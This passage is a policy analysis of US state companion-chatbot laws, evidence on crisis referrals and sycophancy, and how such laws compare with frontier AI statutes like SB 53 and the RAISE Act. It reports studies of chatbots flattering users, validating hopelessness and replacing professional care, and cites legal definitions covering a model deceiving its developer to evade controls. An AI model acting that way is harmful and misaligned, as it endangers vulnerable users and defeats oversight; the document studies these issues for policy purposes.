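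The EFF's point about lockouts applies only indirectly to New York and California, which don't ban minors from chatbots. The objection to vagueness applies more directly, especially to Article 48, which prohibits flattery without defining it. The American Innovators Network, the startup group that opposed SB 1119, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the June draft's rule on excessive sycophancy would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment.

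Age checks affect adults as well. The James Madison Institute wrote that the GUARD Act would keep adults who refuse to provide personal information from using general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and predicted that courts would probably strike down such a broad mandate. Article 48 is milder, since an adult who declines the check should still get the restricted version. The Future of Privacy Forum raised another privacy problem with crisis protocols, which is that an operator may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to notice that someone is suicidal. This would apply to adults too, and it is hard to see how a state could require detection without it.

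The checks may also send children to worse products. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's CSMaP, warns that teenagers could turn to offshore providers or to open models they can run on their own computers. Such models are improving quickly and may have few safeguards. Leicht made nearly the same prediction, but he wanted broader rules that would protect everyone, whereas most free-market critics want fewer rules.

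TechNet's main complaint, apart from its objections to particular clauses, was that operators would face overlapping duties. It told the Assembly committee that a single conversation with a minor could expose an operator to three separate enforcement routes under SB 243 and SB 1119. It also pointed out that the two texts used different legal standards for much of the same sexual content. California later removed some of the overlap, but a company operating nationally faces the same problem across a dozen states. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticizes the GUARD Act partly because it would leave those state laws in place.

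The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks whether parents or the government should decide if chatbots are safe for a child, since families have different values and accept different risks. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes content restrictions, time limits and age checks for all users, and says policymakers should not "scapegoat sycophancy". It recommends that Congress instead fund more research and require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag" that parents could turn on for a child's account.

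The age signal that California's Adam's Law relies on works much like the foundation's flag, although the state then attaches content rules and time limits that the foundation opposes. New York's age check for anyone who wants the restricted features is a better example of what these critics don't want other legislatures to copy.

Most of these objections concern conduct rules and age checks. Even if they are right, they barely apply to a frontier law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan, because such a law need not define flattery or require age checks. The complaints about overlapping state duties and audit costs could also apply to frontier rules.

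### Four questions in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and each matters more to some of these groups than to others.

1. **Do the duties change what a model says?** The parents' case depends on this more than anything else, since a law that changes only help pages protects nobody. It also matters to people who expect a path. If operators comply by adding a banner, regulators will learn little about influencing a model's behavior. Critics would add that any change has to help the children who stay more than it harms those who leave for less careful products.

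2. **Do the legal tools fit catastrophic risk?** Weiss thinks that testing before release would be useful far beyond child safety, while Brundage would rather design the general framework first. The Children's Advocacy Institute doubts that rules on risk assessment can be enforced well even for chatbots. A crisis referral has no obvious counterpart in frontier safety, but an audit does.

3. **Will courts uphold the laws?** Staff of the Assembly committee believed that the First Amendment allows a state to restrict what an AI system produces on its own, while the James Madison Institute expects broad age checks to fail. A ruling that treats a model's output as protected speech would be a serious setback for anyone who hopes to extend conduct rules to other risks. It would do less damage to a rule that only requires a company to report something.

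4. **Has passing them helped or delayed frontier bills?** Revanur's coalition and Leicht's lost window predict opposite effects, but the timing of bills alone cannot show which is right, because other events also changed the politics. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. A frontier bill that advanced after that may owe more to fear of cyberattacks than to anything that happened with companion chatbots.

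## Does a legal duty change what a model says to a person in crisis?

When a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, the models behind the main general assistants now almost always suggest outside help. No published study shows that the companion chatbot laws caused this. OpenAI was facing a wrongful death suit when it retrained ChatGPT's default model, and neither New York's nor California's law had taken effect. There is better evidence that the laws' central duty, the crisis referral, covers the part of the conversation that these models already handle well.

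### How an operator builds a crisis protocol

Suppose a student who is planning an essay with a general assistant writes that she no longer wants to be alive. The reply depends first on how the company trained the model. Companies teach this behavior in post-training, after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad ways of responding. More than 170 clinicians helped, some writing ideal replies and others rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model toward the preferred behavior and tested it again.

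A separate program called a classifier may also scan her message and assign it a score or a category. The operator decides how high the score must be before the app acts, for example by displaying a hotline number, blocking the model's reply or substituting a fixed message.

It might also send the message to a different model. This changes which model answers her without changing either model. OpenAI began testing this kind of routing in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system decides message by message and switches models only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025).

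Other parts of the protocol depend on who the user is and what she has written before. Age prediction may move her to the teenage version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. From January 2027, New York's Article 48 seems to prohibit these summaries for minors, because it bars the use of health information from earlier sessions.

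Finally, an operator can alert a linked parent or have an employee read the conversation. The employee can catch a false alarm before it reaches a parent, but the review takes time and lets a stranger read something very private.

| Part of the protocol | What it changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on preferred replies | How the model tends to answer | Model |
| Classifier | Whether the operator's system notices a risk | Product |
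| Fixed message or banner | What appears in place of the reply or beside it | Product |
| Routing | Which model answers | Product |
| Safety summaries | What the model knows about earlier conversations | Product, with training so that the model uses them well |
| Age prediction | Which version of the product the user gets | Product |
| Parent alerts and human review | Who else learns of the crisis | Product |

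A classifier and a banner could be enough to meet the referral duty, so compliance may depend heavily on how good the classifier is. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested OpenAI's general moderation tool on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. The tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, scoring 0.86 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. When it sorted posts into all four levels, its average F1 score fell to 0.395, and it put too many posts in the most severe level.

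A language model did better, at 0.562, when it followed instructions that the psychiatrist had written. That comparison probably overstates the language model's performance, since the same psychiatrist labeled the posts. Because every post came from a crisis forum, the test can't show how often the tool would raise a false alarm in a chat about homework.

New York's and California's 2025 laws call for the same referral regardless of severity, so a coarse classifier may be adequate for them. Adam's Law requires more when the operator finds a credible and imminent threat to a child. An operator relying on a classifier that exaggerates severity could alert many parents needlessly.

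### What retraining changed

OpenAI's results show that training can change a model's replies substantially in a short time. The company compared its August 2025 GPT-5 model with the version it released that October. It tested both on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and used an automated grader to check whether the replies fully met its guidelines.

| Subject of the conversations | August model | October model |
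|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

In OpenAI's test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in actual ChatGPT traffic on this subject. In hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

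OpenAI wrote the guidelines, built the test and reported the score. The clinicians provided a partial check, but any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore give some replies that a good clinician would consider undesirable.

The weekly estimates of 0.15% of users for possible suicidal planning and 0.07% for psychosis or mania come from the same publication. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% suggest psychosis or mania. The weekly estimate for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT is also 0.15%, though the groups overlap. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change these numbers substantially.

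According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic reported a similar improvement, with Claude Opus 4.5 responding appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safety summaries and more training had further improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases, by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the warning signs came from separate conversations. These percentages are hard to interpret without a starting point, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A technique developed for users in crisis might therefore help against much larger risks, whether or not any law required it.

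### What happens after the first referral

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each conversation, the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. The user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

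Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five chatbots for which the researchers could compare an older and a newer version, the newer one stopped sooner. OpenAI's two models continued through about half as many refusals as their predecessors.

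Repeating a referral after the user refuses it is not clearly better than dropping it. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them, although suicide prevention trainers teach laypeople to work through such obstacles. The chatbots that dropped the referral early were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

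The severity of the disclosure made a modest difference. Chatbots persisted through 1.26 more refusals on average when a user expressed an intention to act than when a user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They were also much more likely to return to the referral after the change of subject.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without an app or standing instructions. Their study is the closest to a compliance test so far, but it can't establish whether an operator obeys SB 243 or Article 47, because the operator may rely on a banner or classifier that the researchers didn't see. It does show that these models refer users to help on their own. A small firm that rents one for a companion app would get a model that already recommends help, unless the firm's instructions suppressed that behavior.

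New York's and California's 2025 laws set no rule for what a chatbot should do after a user refuses help. Oregon's law will require additional intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, but that requirement might not apply if the user only declines the hotline and asks about something else.

### Companion apps do worse

Dedicated companion apps seem to have much more room to improve than general assistants. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of live products. Most of the team works for Singapore's media and technology regulator, and one member is from the research organization FAR.AI. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played one of six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow. The character either had suicidal thoughts without a plan or was explicitly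 planning suicide.

When the character had no plan, coverage of crisis referral was 5.4% in the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and 82.9% in the general assistants. The researchers also counted harmful behaviors, such as validating hopelessness or taking the place of professional care. They found at least five instances in 76.7% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 92.5% of those with Character.AI, depending on the persona, compared with 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

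Grok 4.3 was the exception among the general assistants. It detected the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behavior. Even when a protocol detects a crisis accurately, the user can therefore still receive a harmful reply. The companion apps also got worse when the danger was greater, substituting themselves for professional care almost three times as often at the planning stage as at the earlier stage.

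These results don't prove that any company broke an American law. The characters spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including its colloquial English, and an American user might get different replies. Liao and colleagues graded what the chatbots wrote, so they may not have counted a hotline notice elsewhere on the screen. Their grader was also an OpenAI model, which might favor OpenAI's products. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 5.4% versus 82.9%. If SB 243 had improved these companion apps by mid-2026, this test detected little of that improvement.

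Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found a similar weakness in Replika. They collected 1,674 exchanges between the app and nine simulated users, including some with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. Curiosity and caring were the main emotions in about 60% of its replies, and it almost never expressed disapproval.

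The harmful share reached 62.5% in one group of scenarios about eating disorders. A law limited to suicide and self-harm might not cover those conversations. The 2026 laws in California and New York address disordered eating, but only for minors.

### Indirect distress and sycophancy

Many people in trouble never say so directly. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook, and mentions signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. Each scenario had five signs, which the user mentioned either in one message or one at a time over 21 turns. The support workers decided how strong a response each scenario called for.

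GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, so the drop is not inevitable. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out.

Peart and colleagues also tested the models outside the apps and with reasoning turned off, so ChatGPT may do better than the model in their test. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's May report, because OpenAI tested acute danger, while Peart and colleagues tested warning signs that were each meant to fall short of a crisis on their own.

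They point out that both states' 2025 laws apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also suggest that this focus may help explain the results. A company can write, test and defend a policy for an explicit statement much more easily than one for five remarks scattered through a conversation. If so, the laws may encourage companies to concentrate on the cases that are easiest to recognize. This is speculative. Professionals also find risk hard to recognize. In one group of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

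Sycophancy also harms people who are not in crisis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, March 2026) found that 11 widely used models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119, which quotes the study, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. Users also trusted such models more and wanted to keep using them, so companies have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy.

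Peart and colleagues describe two other experiments that looked at longer use. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those who used a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socializing, though this may be because lonely people use assistants more.

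A hotline notice does not address any of this, but the rules on flattery in Adam's Law and Article 48 might. To test compliance with those rules, an evaluator could adapt Cheng and colleagues' method by giving a model descriptions of bad conduct and comparing how often it approves with how often people do. Adam's Law doesn't prescribe such a test, but an operator could include one in the risk assessment the law requires.

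### Law, lawsuits and publicity

No one appears to have published an audit of compliance with SB 243 or Article 47, or a comparison of the same products before and after either law took effect. The best available evidence about what caused any changes is therefore the order of events, which at OpenAI points more to the Raine lawsuit than to the statutes.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations, and said that work on distress was already underway. The retrained model went into service on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, and New York's law took effect on 5 November. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor noted that some companies were showing crisis resources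 before then.

The laws could still have influenced companies' behavior, because companies often prepare for a rule before it takes effect. New York had enacted its law in May 2025, and California's legislature debated SB 243 all summer. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had good reason to credit legislation, attributed the safety measures at Character.AI, OpenAI and other companies to lawsuits and growing concern about children.

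No existing study can separate these causes. The lawsuits, news coverage and bills all concerned the same failures in the same months, and no comparable group of American users was unaffected by them. Law and litigation are also hard to separate in principle, since SB 243 relies on private lawsuits to enforce it. A company that improves its chatbot because it fears being sued may be responding to the statute, to ordinary negligence law or to both.

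Researchers will have a better opportunity in 2027, when several more states' laws begin. They could run the same conversations in the actual apps from Oregon and from a state with no such law, before and after Oregon's law takes effect. If replies improved only in Oregon, that would be good evidence that the law worked. If they improved everywhere or nowhere, the result would be much harder to interpret, because a company might apply the strictest state's rule nationwide.

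### Do crisis referrals help?

A referral can help only if the user follows it and the service is useful. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research that crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but also evidence that referrals shown with search results do little to make people call. Nepal and colleagues likewise note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide contact it, and that those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

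The models behind general assistants already recommend help almost every time, so a legal duty to refer users adds little unless an operator would otherwise remove the recommendation. Getting users to act on that recommendation would probably achieve more. Nepal and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested which kinds of follow-up do this best.

A chatbot could start by addressing the reasons a person in crisis turned to it. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and many lacked access to a professional or feared burdening someone. A phone number alone doesn't address that fear, but a chatbot that asked about it could explain that crisis lines exist to take such calls. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should make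 the user more prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, and reduce any intention to do harm.

The referral duty still serves a purpose, especially for companion apps. The apps Liao and colleagues tested make so few referrals that requiring more would clearly add something.

### Why a count of referrals is a poor measure

The number of referrals that operators must report each year under SB 243 depends on the classifier's settings as well as on the users. The figures below illustrate this for 100,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a real risk of suicide. They do not describe any company's system.

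| | Sensitive classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real risks caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct referrals | 90 | 70 |
| Mistaken referrals | 999 | about 100 |
| Total reported | 1,089 | about 170 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | about 8% | about 41% |

If the operator switches from the sensitive classifier to the strict one, it will miss 30 people at risk instead of 10. It will also send about 900 fewer hotline notices to people who don't need them, which some users would welcome. The reported figure will fall more than sixfold, so someone reading the state's website might conclude that far fewer users were in danger, even though the users are the same.

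Most flags are false alarms because real cases are so rare. OpenAI says the same about its own estimates and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Two classifiers of very different quality can also produce the same total. One that caught only 50 of the 100 people at risk and wrongly flagged 1.04% of the other conversations would send about 1,089 referrals, just like the sensitive one. In general, the number of referrals is

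$$R = N[ps + (1-p)f]$$

where *N* is the number of conversations, *p* the share that involve real risk, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The law requires the operator to report *R*. Even if the state also knew *N*, it would have one equation with three unknowns and could not work out *s*, which matters most for safety.

Another problem is that the reported total depends on how the operator counts notifications. In Nepal and colleagues' test, a chatbot that recommended help in its first reply and again after each of ten refusals made at least 11 referrals to one user, while a chatbot that stopped at the first refusal made one. If each referral counts as a notification, the first chatbot's operator would report at least 11 times as many as the second's for identical users.

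A regulator would learn more by running a fixed set of test conversations in which clinicians had already judged the risk. It could then measure how many crises a product missed and how many false alarms it raised, and compare the results across companies and years. The test should include users who refuse help and users who reveal their distress gradually, because nearly every general assistant would get full marks on a test limited to explicit first messages.

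### Do required referrals drive people away?

Some users feel rejected by a referral because they have finally told someone about their crisis, the conversation is helping, and then they are given a phone number. If enough of them stop talking or move to an app with fewer safeguards, a rule meant to protect them could leave them worse off.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this worry. The study surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about cases in which a model declined to engage as the user had hoped. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated these refusals 3.64 on average, slightly on the harmful side, and professionals rated them 4.07, about neutral. Across both groups, the average rating was higher for long-term effects (4.07) than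 for immediate ones (3.49).

The sample was small, and most cases came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mainly report bad experiences. The ratings also concern refusals, which the referral duty doesn't require. Under either state's 2025 law, an assistant can show the hotline number and continue the conversation. Most models already do something similar. After the user declined help, 14 of the 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' test offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies.

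So the objection applies mainly to a protocol that replaces the conversation with a script. It is stronger against CHAI, which may withhold a reply when it finds self-harm content, than against a banner above a supportive answer. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted assistants to explain their limits in advance, suggest resources that fit the person's situation and remain supportive afterward. An operator could do all of this while complying with the referral duty.

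Continuing the conversation is also risky, because the user may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Clinicians disagree about how to balance the two risks. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because their clinical approaches put different weight on safety, engagement and cultural context. Legislators who dictated the exact words of a reply would have to take a side in that disagreement.

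## Can the same legal tools be used for catastrophic risk?

Some of the tools in companion chatbot laws can also be used for catastrophic risk. A law can require a company to test a model, record its methods and let an outsider check the records, whether the danger is harm to a child or help with a weapon. But Adam's Law puts these duties on the operator and starts them when the public gets access. A frontier law that copied either choice would have large gaps. California also seems to have taken part of its chatbot audit from an earlier frontier bill.

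### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law does not cover a startup that rents another company's model for a companion app, however many users the startup has.

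SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
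- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many separate deaths among a chatbot's users would not qualify, because they would not arise from a single incident.

A large developer must publish a safety framework. It describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) from theft. It also covers risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company but requires it to follow its framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, at least until the company changes it. The company may do so if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their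 results and the role of any outside evaluators.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model's weights. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary.

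SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a suspected violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Someone who works only on how a chatbot talks to teenagers probably would not qualify.

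The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing that penalty.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

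New York is stricter about reporting and supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of when they know or reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York's act has no whistleblower protection, and it expressly creates no private right of action.

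### The four laws compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated party | Frontier developer; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Same as SB 243, but most duties apply only if it admits children |
| Trigger | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Same, with a link to New York | Offering the chatbot in California | Offering it in California; a new or substantially modified release |
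| Conduct or process rule | Process | Process | Both | Both |
| Testing before release | Whatever the developer's framework calls for | Same as SB 53 | None | Documented risk assessment; no prescribed tests |
| Outside audit | None | None | None | From 2029, for larger operators |
| Public disclosure | Framework; report on each new model | Same, plus a state list of large developers | Crisis protocol; referral counts | Child safety policy; audit summary |
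| Who may sue | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general | Injured people | Public prosecutors; harmed children, for some violations |

Adam's Law, which covers children, is more demanding than SB 53 in several respects. SB 53 has no counterpart to its audits or its list of things a chatbot should not say. Its penalties can also be higher. The penalty for a negligent violation is up to $5,000 per affected child, so an operator whose violation affects 201 children could owe more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

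### Rewriting the risk assessment

Rewriting a clause shows which parts of a chatbot law would be useful against catastrophic risk. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment built around covered harms. With catastrophic risk in their place, and everything else unchanged, the clause would read roughly as follows:

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to users, it must document an assessment of the chatbot's catastrophic risks. The assessment must summarize the results of every evaluation, describe the methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce any risk it has found.

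Many of the same tools can be used for catastrophic risk. A company can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, record the result and explain the method. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and results, but it requires less detail about methods. The duty to justify relying on public benchmarks would be a useful addition, because a developer can train a model to refuse exactly the questions in a public test of dangerous knowledge.

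The rewritten clause would make SB 53 considerably stricter by adding a duty to reduce the risk. Developers must currently follow their own frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't separately require them to make a dangerous model safer. The clause would also improve how SB 53 handles updates. SB 53 lets each developer say in its framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report, while Adam's Law sets one definition of a substantial modification for every operator.

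That definition would still miss some changes. A customer can connect an unchanged model to new tools or fine-tune a downloaded copy, giving it abilities that the original assessment did not cover.

The clause has more serious problems with evidence. An operator assessing risks to children can study complaints, lawsuits and millions of ordinary conversations. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted catastrophes, and ordinary sampling is a poor substitute. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. A tester who runs 3,000 independent conversations will probably see at least one:

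$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a tester needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company might accept that rate for excessive flattery, but not for a working weapon design, particularly because an attacker will search for the failure deliberately. Assessors of frontier risks therefore have to test what a model can do under deliberate attack, whereas assessors of risks to children can learn a great deal from what it usually does.

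Catastrophic risk also lacks an identifiable victim. Adam's Law defines a covered harm as one caused by the child's own use of the chatbot, and it measures psychological harm by its effect on a reasonable child. The victims of a biological weapons attack may never have used the model, though the attacker may have. If a model evades its developer's control, there may be no user at all. Penalties per affected child and lawsuits by harmed children therefore have no obvious equivalent for catastrophic risk. Survivors could sue after a catastrophe, but the company might be unable to pay for damage on that scale, and the law would already have failed in its main purpose of preventing the harm.

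The rewritten duty also begins too late. It applies once users get access, but a frontier model can be dangerous earlier, while the company is using it internally to write code or run experiments. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could evade the company's controls. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Adam's Law, by contrast, excludes chatbots that an entity offers only to its own staff for work. That exclusion makes sense in a law about children, but in a frontier law it would exempt some of the most important uses.

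Finally, the clause regulates the wrong company. An operator that rents a model cannot secure the model's weights and may know little about its training. If 500 small firms rented the same model, each would have to assess its usefulness for building weapons, and few would have the expertise. Adam's Law lets a company do one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, but it does not make the developer responsible for assessing the model on behalf of everyone who rents it.

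A legislature could fix these problems by putting the duty on the developer and starting it before internal use. The result would closely resemble California's *SB 1047*, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to assess a model before releasing it or using it for anything except training and evaluation. They would also have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Adam's Law has no such prohibition, so an operator may release a chatbot once it has taken reasonable measures.

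### Which way the borrowing ran

The similarity to SB 1047 is probably not a coincidence, at least in the audit provisions. Adam's Law and SB 1047 both require auditors to examine the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". In SB 1047, these people were responsible for "ensuring compliance by the developer" and by its staff and contractors. In Adam's Law, they are responsible for "those controls by the operator" and by the same groups, which reads awkwardly, as if someone had swapped a few words in an existing sentence. Both also require the company to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the product is available plus five years.

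The drafters may have copied this language from another bill that had already borrowed it. They probably added it late, since the 25 June draft left the contents of audit reports to the attorney general's regulations and LegiScan records further amendments on 17 and 28 August.

The origin of the risk assessment is less certain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the bill's framework to the ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, not to a frontier bill. The final version moved closer to SB 53 by replacing an annual assessment with one before each new or substantially modified release, which is roughly when SB 53 requires a transparency report. But industry groups had objected to annual assessments, which gave the drafters a reason for the change unrelated to SB 53. The two bills also share a $500 million revenue threshold, but that alone is weak evidence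 that the drafters borrowed from SB 53.

Child-protection law is another plausible source of the idea that companies should assess risks before release. The Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned the California Age-Appropriate Design Act as an earlier attempt to regulate online services that children are likely to use. That 2022 act required companies to assess a new service's risks to children before offering it, so the idea was familiar in California before SB 1047.

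According to the Assembly committee, the June draft took its test for excessive sycophancy from the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of "dark patterns". These are interfaces that subvert or impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The enacted law dropped the sycophancy test but kept a ban on dark patterns in the design of its safety features and controls. In the committee's July analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed the bill, cited the cost of European audits as a warning. This shows that the critics knew of the European rules, but it is little evidence of where the drafters got theirs.

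Both companion chatbot bills and catastrophic risk bills have included audit clauses, but legislators have often removed them. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that amendments on third-party assessments followed the recommendations of a state working group on frontier models. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one draft of that bill would have started annual audits in 2030, but the enacted law requires none. Legislators also removed the audits from SB 243. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the RAISE Act's requirements, but the final version of the act omits it.

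Illinois was the first state to keep the requirement in a frontier law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, two months before Newsom signed Adam's Law. The act otherwise largely follows the California and New York laws and includes whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits begin in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and must evaluate substantial compliance and the company's internal controls.

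Existing chatbot operators have until January 2029 for their first audit under Adam's Law, a year after the Illinois audits of frontier developers begin. Regulators are therefore at least as likely to apply experience from frontier audits to chatbot audits as the reverse. This weakens one argument that companion laws will lead to frontier rules, which is that regulators will learn to audit chatbots first and frontier developers later.

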